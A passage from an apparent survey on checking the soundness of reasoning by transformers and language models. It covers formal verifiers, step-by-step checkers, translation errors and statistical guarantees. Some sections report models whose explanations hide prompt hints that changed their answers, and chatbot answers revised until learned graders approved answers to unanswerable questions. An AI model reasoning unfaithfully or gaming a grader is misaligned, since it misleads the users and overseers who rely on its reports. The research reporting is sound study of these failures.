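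Networks did better in later experiments. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to write out each step of forward chaining before answering. Trained only on rules-first puzzles, it reached an accuracy of 1.0 on that kind and 0.999 on the other kind. Learning to apply one rule at a time is evidently much easier than learning to do the whole search in a single pass.

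Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, asked whether a network could learn to reason deductively in a single pass. They paired each puzzle with a near copy that had the opposite answer. For example, they might remove a rule that the proof needs and add a useless rule with the same conclusion, keeping the number of rules the same. The pairing reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019. They also trained the networks to write out the steps, but had them give only the answer in the tests of single-pass reasoning.

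With these changes and up to 128 layers, answering directly became about as accurate as writing out the steps, even on answers-first puzzles the network had not trained on. This held only for puzzles of up to six rounds, the maximum in training, and writing out the steps still worked better on longer ones. Vompa and Tammet also point out that a low correlation does not remove every shortcut, since a network might learn to tell the original puzzles from the altered copies and use different statistics for each.

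Training on easy cases can be enough for harder ones. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained on examples requiring at most four steps generalised to tests requiring up to eleven. But the evidence varies by task. On the standard test in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), every network was at least 87 percent accurate at finding assignments that make a formula true, but tests on unfamiliar combinations raised doubts that transformers learn a systematic meaning for "not" from data alone.

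These results weaken the pessimistic reading of the 2022 experiment, that networks trained on examples will always rely on crude shortcuts. But a high test score still doesn't prove that a network reasons soundly. György and colleagues explain why with two simple tasks. In one, the network must decide whether the first of two 50-bit numbers is greater than *or equal to* the second; in the other, it must decide whether the first is strictly greater. The answers differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 10¹⁵ random pairs. A network that learned the wrong task would almost certainly get a perfect score on any random test of practical size.

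Someone who knows that the two tasks differ on equal numbers can include a pair of equal numbers in the test. But for reasoning in ordinary language, nobody knows all the cases a test would need to include.

### Transformers built by hand

Transformers can represent sound reasoning, and the failures above come from training. Zhang and colleagues also chose weights for BERT by hand and proved that, with n layers, it can solve all of their puzzles that need at most n − 2 rounds of forward chaining. The first layer reads the puzzle, and each later layer carries out one round. They built the standard 12-layer version, which solved puzzles of up to ten rounds with 100 percent accuracy.

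The induction proof works for this network because its designers know what each layer does. Each layer acts as a sound inference rule: if every statement marked as proved before the layer follows from the premises, then so does every statement marked as proved after it.

In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to a harder problem, 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment satisfies a list of clauses with at most three literals each. Their transformer writes out a search as its chain of thought, assuming a value for a letter, deducing what follows, and backtracking when it reaches a contradiction. They proved that this gives the correct answer for every formula up to a chosen size, though larger formulas require a larger network and the written search can become exponentially long. They also trained transformers on records of such searches.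 These networks performed well on unfamiliar kinds of formula of the sizes they had trained on, but much worse on longer ones.

A proof about hand-built weights does not apply to trained ones, even if training starts from the hand-built weights. György and colleagues describe a demonstration by Guy Van den Broeck, a co-author of the BERT study, in which a transformer began with weights that solved a logic problem exactly. Training it further to predict the next word on correct examples of the same problem could destroy that solution. Ordinary training rewards high probabilities for the answers in the examples, and the weights that achieve this best may not be right on every input.

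### Proofs about trained weights

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of trained transformers with only one layer and one attention head. In the main experiments, their task was to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

This task has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which was over 99 percent. But each additional number in the list multiplies the computation required by 64. The researchers wanted shorter proofs based on an understanding of the weights. They had found that the attention head mostly picks out the largest number and that the rest of the network copies it to the output. A proof can therefore bound how far each part departs from this pattern in the worst case, without checking every list.

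One such proof guaranteed an accuracy above 90 percent with thousands of times less computation than trying every input. Proofs that used even less computation gave weaker guarantees, some of them about 80 percent or lower. The main obstacle was small, unexplained irregularities in the weights. A proof has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer at once, although in practice they largely cancel out.

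Soundness requires a proven accuracy of 100 percent, at least on the inputs the network answers. A guarantee of 95 percent would not be enough, because it would not show which answers are wrong.

Bound propagation, the basic technique of neural-network verification, provides guarantees for every input in a chosen range. It starts with upper and lower limits on the inputs and computes each layer's limits from those of the layer before. If the true values lie within the limits before a layer, they also lie within the limits after it, so by induction the limits hold for every layer.

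Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

We want to prove that y is always below 1.5. Both neurons have inputs between −1 and 1, so their outputs are between 0 and 1, and y is between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove this. They allow h₁ and h₂ to be 1 at the same time, which cannot happen because one requires x = 1 and the other x = −1.

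A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of the range. This gives

h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2

Adding these limits cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property. In larger networks, the straight lines may also be too loose. A verifier can then split the problem into cases by the sign of a neuron's input, as Marabou's proof trees do.

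People have used these methods to prove that small changes to an image's pixels cannot change how a network classifies it, or that a collision-avoidance network never recommends a certain turn when another aircraft is far away. The guarantee covers the deployed network only if the verifier accounts for its rounding errors, as the networks with hidden triggers showed.

The networks used to test verification tools have grown considerably. An early benchmark for collision avoidance used networks with 300 neurons each. In 2022, the annual verification competition VNN-COMP included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, although some of the properties to be verified let only a few pixels vary. Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which loosens the bounds that verifiers compute. The image transformers in the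 2023 competition had fewer than 100,000 weights, while large language models have billions.

Bound propagation faces another obstacle besides size when applied to a language model's reasoning. The method needs a range of numerical inputs and a condition on the outputs, and nobody knows how to write "the premises are true" and "the conclusion follows from them" in that form for ordinary text.

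## Checking a language model's reasoning step by step

Researchers can check what a language model writes even when they cannot prove anything about its weights. They usually translate each sentence of a chain of thought into a formula and have a solver test whether that formula follows from the earlier ones. A sound solver makes this test reliable, but a language model normally translates the sentences and supplies any unstated premises, and it can get either wrong.

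### One chain of thought, checked

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a checker for reasoning outside mathematics and programming. In their example, a document grants benefits to any child under 21 who lives with a parent. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023, and a language model answers in four steps:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
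2. Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023.
3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.
4. Therefore, Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023.

VeriCoT starts with an empty list of accepted formulas. For each step, a language model translates the sentence into a formula F, and the SMT solver Z3 checks F against the list. If the list entails ¬F, the step is a contradiction. If the list entails F, the step passes and VeriCoT adds F to the list. If it entails neither, a language model looks for a further premise in the question, the document or common sense. This premise must be consistent with the list, and together they must entail F. If no such premise is found, the step is "ungrounded". If the model cannot translate a sentence into the solver's language, the sentence is "untranslatable".

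Step 1 does not follow from an empty list, but the question states it, so VeriCoT adds it as a premise. Step 2 needs a premise from common sense:

age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

The step follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18. Step 3 follows from the document's rule because anyone 18 or younger is under 21. Step 4 follows from the formulas already on the list, so the whole chain passes.

Suppose step 2 had put Charlie's age at 15 or less. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction, but with these formulas it would find only that the step lacks support, because an age of 15 or less is compatible with an age of 18 or less. A contradiction would also require a lower limit, such as the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17. The verdict on a step can therefore depend on which true premises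 the language model supplied.

### What a passing chain shows

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on artificial puzzles made of facts and rules from ProofWriter, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and tax-law questions from SARA. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, for the translation. The last column below is calculated from their other figures.

| Test set | Chains that passed | Correct answers, all chains | Correct answers, passing chains | Correct answers, failing chains |
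|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | about 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | about 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | about 79% |

A pass from VeriCoT is strong evidence of a correct answer on ProofWriter but very weak evidence on BioASQ, where chains that failed were correct almost as often as chains that passed. ProofWriter's sentences are already close to logical formulas, which probably explains much of the difference. These figures compare VeriCoT's verdicts with the final answers, not with a human judgement of each step, so a chain that passes and reaches the right answer counts as a success even if one of its steps is bad.

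VeriCoT needs its search for premises to be usable, since only 3.3 percent of the ProofWriter chains passed without it. But the search can also hide a fallacy. Suppose a chain of thought infers that a tank is filling because its warning light is on, and the only rule on the list is that the light is on whenever the tank is filling. This inference affirms the consequent, so the solver will not accept it from that list. A language model prompted for a supporting premise could then generate "if the light is on, the tank is filling". This premise is consistent with the list and makes the step valid, so the error is now a false premise instead of an invalid inference.

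VeriCoT shows users the premises it inferred, and a second language model can judge whether they are acceptable. The second model accepted 83.9 percent of the common-sense premises for SARA and 93.0 percent for BioASQ. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they can prove only that the translated steps follow from the inferred premises, and cannot guarantee that the original chain or the premises are correct.

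They also let the language model revise chains that failed. On ProofWriter, this raised the pass rate from 45.2 to 60.1 percent, but accuracy among passing chains fell from 94.1 to 90.1 percent, and accuracy over all questions also fell slightly. Some revisions evidently made a chain easier to verify without making its answer right.

### Other designs for checking a step

One alternative is to make the model write steps small enough for a fixed rule to cover each one. *PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model premises in ordinary English and requires a structured answer that names two premises, a rule and a conclusion for each step. A reasoning engine works out every conclusion the rules permit and compares the model's conclusion with the closest one. The problems take two steps and include two irrelevant premises.

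In this system, a step is correct if it follows the rules of Non-Axiomatic Logic, some of which do not preserve truth. For example, one rule permits the conclusion "robins are penguins" from "robins are birds" and "penguins are birds", with two numbers that indicate how well the evidence supports it. The grading also gives partial credit. A conclusion can earn 75 points, with 50 for those two numbers and only 5 for the subject, so a conclusion about the wrong subject could still score 70. Such grades may help in training a model, but a high grade does not establish that a step is valid.

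*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks a language model's claims while it reasons. The model solves logic puzzles by making one claim at a time, such as "Alice's pet is the cat". A program keeps a table of the values still possible for each person, rejects any claim that contradicts the table, and fills in any values that follow from the accepted claims. On 35 puzzles from a public benchmark, the model solved 80 percent this way, and 97 percent when the program also suggested which unknown to work on next.

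Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the program tests only whether a claim is consistent with earlier claims. If a clue rules out the dog for Alice, the program will accept either the cat or the fish as a guess. In a test on six puzzles, the model solved every puzzle in three runs with suggestions alone, but only 72 percent with checking alone. It rarely contradicted itself on these puzzles, and its main problem was getting stuck. The comparison with ordinary chain of thought, which scored 0 percent on the 35 puzzles, may be unreliable. When they ran a larger model on other puzzles, the ordinary methods also scored 0 percent, because a program misread the answers.

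A check may also fail because the step was mistranslated. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish translation errors from reasoning errors by translating each step twice, once directly and once after restating it more strictly. If the translations disagree, or the failure disappears after a small rewording that still fits the text, SymDiag attributes the failure to the translation. Otherwise it tests whether the earlier formulas together with ¬F are satisfiable. If they are, the solver can produce a counterexample showing where the step fails.

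Before this auditing, 20.1 percent of cases failed because the translation was not a valid program. After three rounds, almost none did. These were syntax errors, though, and two translations by the same language model can agree on the same wrong meaning. Cui and colleagues tested SymDiag on 240 chains that people had labelled by hand as sound or defective. It achieved an F1 score of 70.7 out of 100, which is what a detector would get if 71 percent of its positive verdicts were right and it found 71 percent of the actual positive cases. SymDiag scored higher than the language-model judges and the reward model they compared it with, but it still misjudged many chains.

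### Local checks as a sign of reliability

In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) check each step separately, using only the premises and earlier steps that the model cites for it. A mistranslated sentence therefore affects only the steps that rely on it. They tested five language models on benchmarks where the answer is "true", "false" or "uncertain". On the three benchmarks that allow all three answers, the models proposed 4.4 steps per problem on average, and a theorem prover confirmed 93 percent of them.

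The share of confirmed steps predicted how often the model's own answer was right:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, some steps confirmed | Accuracy, all steps confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| ProofWriter | 65.5% | 91.3% |
| ProverQA | 57.1% | 65.3% |

On ProverQA, more than a third of the answers were wrong even when every step passed. In most of their mistakes on problems with a definite answer, the models took valid steps but stopped too early and answered "uncertain". A step checker misses these mistakes because it tests whether each step is sound, not whether the chain is complete.

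Canoğlu and Qara therefore let the prover try again whenever a model answered "uncertain", using the original premises and the confirmed steps. The retries changed 378 answers, and 326 of the new ones were correct. Of the 52 wrong ones, 41 came from self-contradictory translations, from which the prover could derive anything.

A single word can cause this. Suppose the premises are that the light is on if a tank is either full or leaking but not both, that the tank is full and leaking, and that the light is off. These premises are consistent. But if the translator reads "either ... or" as the ordinary ∨, the first two imply that the light is on, which contradicts the third. From that contradiction, the prover can derive that the tank is empty using only valid steps.

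### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon sells a checker of this kind for chatbots that answer questions about company policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. A language model first translates the policy document into rules, which experts can inspect and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver tests whether the rules and premises entail the conclusion.

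One example is about admission to a park. The low-season price is $37.50, seniors get 40 percent off, and any discount carries a $10 fee. With 10 percent tax, a senior pays $35.75. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this is not enough. The answer is wrong because visitors can also buy credits worth a dollar each for 60 cents, although using them limits the discount to 25 percent. The price before tax is then $38.13, which the senior can pay with 15 credits, costing $9, and $23.13 in cash. With tax, the total is $35.34. The solver found this counterexample, while two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer.

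The solver's verdict here is "satisfiable", meaning the answer is consistent with the rules but does not follow from them. Other verdicts are "valid", "invalid" if the rules contradict the answer, and "impossible" if they contradict its premises. The service can also report that the translations disagree, that it found no translation, or that the text is too complex.

An and colleagues report a soundness above 99 percent, but they define the term differently from logicians. Their soundness is

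1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

so a checker that never approved anything would score 100 percent. They tested the service on 563 answers about policy documents, three times each, using policies that no person had corrected. Human annotators had supplied the original correct answers, and the researchers made most of the wrong ones by removing or changing conditions.

When three language models all had to agree on the translation, soundness was 99.4 percent. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 10 were wrong, or about 6 percent. It approved only 14.9 percent of the correct answers. Using a single translation raised that share to 28.0 percent but lowered soundness to 98.4 percent.

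AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", but in the test by An and colleagues, ordinary accuracy, the share of all answers classified correctly, was 42.4 percent.

A low approval rate can still be acceptable if a wrong approval would be serious and a person can handle the remaining questions. People can also improve the results by correcting the rules. For one airline's refund policy, several hours of corrections raised the share of correct answers approved from 25.0 to 45.5 percent and removed both wrong approvals. However, the test had only 62 cases, and the team had used some of them while correcting the rules. The first translation of the policy into rules had missed exceptions. For example, one rule denied refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, although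 another granted them to passengers who were denied boarding. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced tools that automate some of these corrections, including one for ambiguous translations.

### Learned graders

A simpler approach is to have another network judge the reasoning. Developers train networks called process reward models to score each step, and they also prompt general language models to act as judges. Neither method requires translating the reasoning into logic, so both can grade almost any text.

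An and colleagues compared several learned judges with Amazon's service on the same policy questions. The judges graded whole answers, so their error rates on single steps might differ.

| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Language-model judges, three verdicts agree | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% |
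| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several responses | 21.1% | 86.3% |

The judges approve many more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be the better choice for a user who needs an answer to most questions and can tolerate some mistakes.

Testing a learned grader on labelled examples gives a statistical estimate of how often it is wrong on similar text, so even a very high score is not a soundness theorem. The theorem for a certificate checker covers every input because someone proved that each check in the program preserves truth. A learned grader is a trained network and has no such list of checks. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for symbolic verifiers, makes the same distinction: when a language model translates into Lean, a sound kernel still checks the result, while a learned judge makes soundness probabilistic.

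The difference matters most when a system revises its work until the grader approves. An and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrite rejected answers up to ten times, using the grader's feedback. Fourteen of the questions had no answer in the source document. A single language model acting as judge eventually approved answers to all fourteen, a panel of three judges approved answers to nine, and Amazon's service approved an answer to one. Each round kept the answers that passed and changed the rest, so this could happen without the model intending to deceive the grader.

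### Formulas that do not mean what the sentence meant

Symbolic checkers avoid this weakness in the inference but not in the translation. Translators make mistakes even in mathematics, where the language is unusually precise. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 19 percent of the translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

 

A translator could, for example, mistranslate the theorem that every continuous function on a non-empty compact set K attains its maximum. A correct translation states that there is a point x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. If the translator swaps the two quantifiers, the formula states only that for every y in K there is an x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is true of any function because x can be y itself. Lean will accept a proof of this formula, and nothing in the proof will show that the formula no longer expresses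 the original theorem.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined statements that Lean accepted as well formed but reviewers rejected as inaccurate translations. Of 145 rejections across seven systems, 132 were real translation errors, including statements that were true by definition and hypotheses that nothing could satisfy. Even reference translations can be wrong. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) describes a benchmark problem whose official Lean version uses a different sum from the English text.

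The worst mistake in checking a chain of thought is a translation that repairs a bad step. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*. They took steps that people had marked as valid, altered them to make them invalid, and gave both versions to eight translation systems. If Lean could prove the translation of an altered step, the system had probably corrected it. The benchmark contains 12,784 steps and their altered counterparts.

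In one case, the researchers took a step that assumed 3ˣ = 5 and made the step false by changing a 45 to 51. The translator Kimina had correctly treated x as a real number in the original step, but treated it as a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premises became contradictory and the false claim followed from them.

All four systems trained specifically for translation often made silent corrections, and the ones that handled valid steps best made them most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, made them much less often. A likely reason is that translators learn mainly from true statements, for which a provable output is usually correct. The test gives only a lower limit on the number of unfaithful translations, because it misses formulas that have the right truth value but the wrong meaning.

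Silent correction is also a danger for tools that comment on people's arguments. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (*LeanSide*, 2026) built a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean and returns comments in English. They point out that if such a tool quietly repaired a flawed argument, students would find it harder to tell whether it had understood and checked their reasoning.

LeanSide shows students an English version of each formula so they can see how it interpreted what they wrote. This helps, but *FormalRx* (2026), which sorts translation errors into 28 categories, warns that translating back into English can hide a mistake, because the second translation may restore meaning that the first one lost. Amazon's comparison of several translations catches errors that the models do not share. *FOL-Proof* (2026) instead verifies translations with a deterministic semantics, or fixed rules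 of meaning. A person still has to judge whether those rules match what people mean by the sentences, because a solver cannot check this.

### Written steps and the computation behind them

Even from a perfect translation, we learn only about the text, because a language model may not have reached its answer by the steps it wrote down. Canoğlu and Qara say they do not assume that their confirmed steps explain the model's internal reasoning.

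The best-known experiment on this question is by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a hidden bias in the prompt, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent across 13 tasks. Their explanations almost never mentioned the bias. In one example, a model had to judge whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". With an unbiased prompt, it explained that this was part of football. With a prompt biased towards "implausible", it wrote that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in another sport.

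That explanation would be hard for a step checker to reject. VeriCoT might accept the premise about the yard line as common sense, and the conclusion follows from it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. They put hints about the answer into the prompt and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The result still shows that training a model to write longer reasoning does not by itself make it disclose what influenced its answer.

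If the premises are true, the formal translation is correct and every step follows, then the conclusion is true, however the model found it. But a user who reads the steps to predict how the model will answer the next question, or to find out whether it is relying on something it should not, needs them to reflect the model's computation. A solver cannot test whether they do, because the text it receives may not mention a hint that changed the answer.

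## Statistical guarantees for chains of reasoning

If the premises of a valid argument are true, so is its conclusion. But a language model's premises and steps are often only likely to be correct, and a long chain of likely steps can end in an unlikely conclusion. Probability theory limits how much certainty a chain can lose. Researchers have also developed methods that guarantee that a whole answer is correct with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. Each guarantee holds only on average, and its usefulness depends on what it averages over.

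### How uncertainty adds up

Define the uncertainty of a statement, written u, as the probability that it is false. If premises A₁, ..., Aₙ entail a conclusion C, then

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + ... + u(Aₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this theorem to Patrick Suppes in 1966. Ernest Adams later built a logic of uncertain premises on it.

To prove it, we assign the models probabilities that add up to 1. The uncertainty of a statement is the total probability of the models in which it is false. Since the premises entail C, at least one premise is false in every model where C is false. The sum of the premises' uncertainties includes the probability of each of these models at least once, so it is at least u(C).

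The tank example shows that the loss can be as large as the theorem allows. The premises V → T, T → L and V entail V ∧ L. Suppose the eight models have these probabilities, with the other four at zero:

| V | T | L | Probability | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 97% | none |
| true | false | false | 1% | V → T |
| true | true | false | 1% | T → L |
| false | false | false | 1% | V |

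If an argument has three premises that are each 99 percent certain, its conclusion can be as little as 97 percent certain. A worst case like this exists whenever the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them.

When an argument has many premises, each can be almost certain and the conclusion still false. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 loses" is 99.9 percent certain, and the same is true for every other ticket. Together these statements entail that no ticket wins, which is certainly false. Adams and Levine pointed out in 1975 that this paradox depends on having many premises.

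Redundant premises lower the limit on a conclusion's uncertainty. Suppose a conclusion requires that a pump is on, with uncertainty 1/11, and that at least one of two valves is open, with uncertainty 2/11 that each one is open. Adding all three uncertainties gives a limit of 5/11. But the valve requirement fails only if both valves are closed, which has probability at most 2/11, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 3/11.

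### Fifty steps at 99 percent

Suppose a chain of thought has 50 steps, and we treat "this step preserves truth" as a premise for each one. If the starting premises are true and every step preserves truth, the conclusion is true. If the starting premises are true but each step has a 1 percent chance of failing to preserve truth, the theorem guarantees only that the conclusion is true with probability at least 50 percent.

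If errors are independent, the chance that all 50 steps are good is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5 percent, as calculated earlier. The guaranteed figure is lower because each bad step might occur in a different chain. The errors might also all occur in the same 1 percent of chains, which would leave 99 percent without any error. A per-step accuracy of 99 percent is compatible with all three cases. For 100 steps, the guaranteed figure is zero and the figure under independence is about 37 percent. To guarantee that 99 percent of 50-step chains have no errors, without assuming independence, we would need each step to be 99.98 percent reliable.

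Real errors are often not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models were more likely to make a mistake when the text they were continuing already contained their own mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not. This effect does not change the chance of a perfect chain, since it begins only after the first error. However, even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at the hundredth turn than at the start. Raising accuracy on early steps to the power of the chain's length will therefore overestimate how often such a model completes a long chain correctly.

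### Correcting errors along the way

These calculations assume that nobody catches a bad step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much correction can help. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one error per thousand moves has effectively no chance of completing the puzzle in a single pass.

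Their system, MAKER, made a separate request to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. The request contained the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. MAKER repeated it until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct answer wins with probability

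1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.99 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps. Our 50-step chain would then be correct with a probability of at least 99.995 percent, a bound we get by adding up the error probabilities of its steps. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

MAKER used a lead of three votes and completed all the moves without an error. Some steps needed far more votes than would be expected if errors were independent, including one that took 18 rounds. Meyerson and colleagues found that roughly 10 percent of answers longer than about 700 tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time) were wrong, so they discarded long or badly formatted answers. This reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

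The experiment is strong evidence that a high error rate per answer does not prevent reliable long chains. But the prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether a model can follow one, not whether it can find one. If that strategy had been wrong, all the votes could have gone to the wrong move. Voting also works best when answers are easy to compare, as with moves in a puzzle.

Majority voting can also help with checking arguments. According to *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), each of two language models gave unanimous verdicts on a proof less often as the number of verdicts rose from one to seven. Their verdicts evidently vary between runs, and a majority vote can correct some of the resulting mistakes, but not a mistake that a model makes nearly every time.

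### ARES: scoring each step on what survived before it

A checker that reads a whole chain may accept a step because it follows from an earlier mistake. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts from the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The model miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, then multiplies out incorrectly to get 5x = 9x − 20, and concludes that x = 5. The last step follows from the one before it, but the correct answer is x = 14.

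ARES, a method by You et al., separates the base claims given in the problem from the claims the model derives. An entailment model, usually a prompted language model, estimates the probability that a set of premises entails a claim. They call a chain *hard-sound* if this probability is exactly 1 for every derived claim, with all earlier claims as premises. Few chains in ordinary language meet that standard, so ARES replaces it with a score for each claim.

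To calculate the scores, ARES goes through the chain many times. If the entailment model gives the first derived claim a probability of 0.8, ARES keeps that claim as a premise in about 80 percent of the runs and leaves it out of the rest. It then asks how probable the second claim is given only the premises that it kept in that run. Suppose the answer is 0.9 with the first claim and 0.1 without it. The second claim's score is

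0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A claim that relies on a rejected step therefore gets a low score, but other claims can still get high scores.

Exact scores would require every combination of kept and discarded claims, so ARES estimates them from N runs. For a chain with m derived claims, all the estimates are within ε of the exact scores with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

By a standard inequality, the chance that any one estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Summing this bound over the m claims gives the formula. For ten claims, 265 runs are enough to get every score within 0.1 with 90 percent probability.

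This theorem guarantees much less than the paper's title suggests. It compares the estimated scores with the scores that the same entailment model would give after infinitely many runs. If the entailment model accepted every claim, all the scores would be 1 and the theorem would still hold. You et al. acknowledge that ARES can only improve on a model that already judges entailment correctly.

The evidence that ARES finds errors therefore comes from tests, which compared it with other methods on four datasets, using two entailment models. The figures below are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for sound and unsound claims.

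| Dataset | Entailment model | ARES | Trusting all earlier claims | Judging the whole chain at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| PRMBench | Qwen3-4B | 0.636 | 0.641 | 0.675 |
| DeltaBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| DeltaBench | Qwen3-4B | 0.498 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| ClaimTrees | GPT-4o-mini | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
| ClaimTrees | Qwen3-4B | 0.723 | 0.480 | 0.502 |
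| Recipes | GPT-4o-mini | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |
| Recipes | Qwen3-4B | 0.517 | 0.384 | 0.366 |

You et al. count ARES as best or level with the best in five of the eight settings. Its largest advantage was on ClaimTrees, an artificial dataset they designed to contain errors that carry over from one step to the next. Its score there stayed at 0.89 or above on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. On PRMBench and DeltaBench, which contain more natural reasoning, trusting all earlier claims worked almost as well as ARES.

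### Conformal methods: removing claims until the rest is reliable

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning a rough confidence score into a guarantee. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it by splitting an answer into separate claims, giving each a confidence score, and removing those that score below a threshold. One way to score a claim is to count how often it appears in five other answers to the same question.

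We set the threshold using questions whose answers people have labelled claim by claim. For each question, we find the lowest threshold such that every claim left in the answer is correct at that threshold and any higher one. If we have 19 labelled questions and want 90 percent reliability, we sort their 19 thresholds and use the 18th smallest for new questions.

The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 19 old questions and the new one is equally likely. Random sampling from a single source satisfies this. The new question's safe threshold, which we don't know, is then equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions. There is an 18/20 probability that it is no higher than the threshold we chose, in which case the filtered answer contains no false claims. In general, with n labelled questions and an allowed error rate α, we use the threshold in position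 (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

This proof holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores lead to more deletions. On competition mathematics problems, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of GPT-4's answers that were fully correct by about 15 percentage points while removing around 10 percent of its claims. On biographies, the share rose from about 25 to 80 percent, but roughly half the claims were removed. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 was asked to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i² = −1. It mistook i⁻²⁵ for i and answered 3i. The filtered version kept the correct steps i⁵ = i and i⁴⁵ = i but no longer gave a sum.

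The guarantee "correct with probability 1 − α" is an average over the choice of labelled questions and the new question, so it does not apply to each question separately. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, a method that is right on every easy question and 80 percent of the hard ones meets a 90 percent guarantee. Reliability can also be above or below the target for a particular set of labelled questions. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples into halves, the measured reliability had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

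An empty answer also counts as correct. Suppose 10 percent of filtered answers contain an error and 60 percent are empty. The 90 percent guarantee holds, but a quarter of the non-empty answers contain an error.

### Keeping the supporting steps

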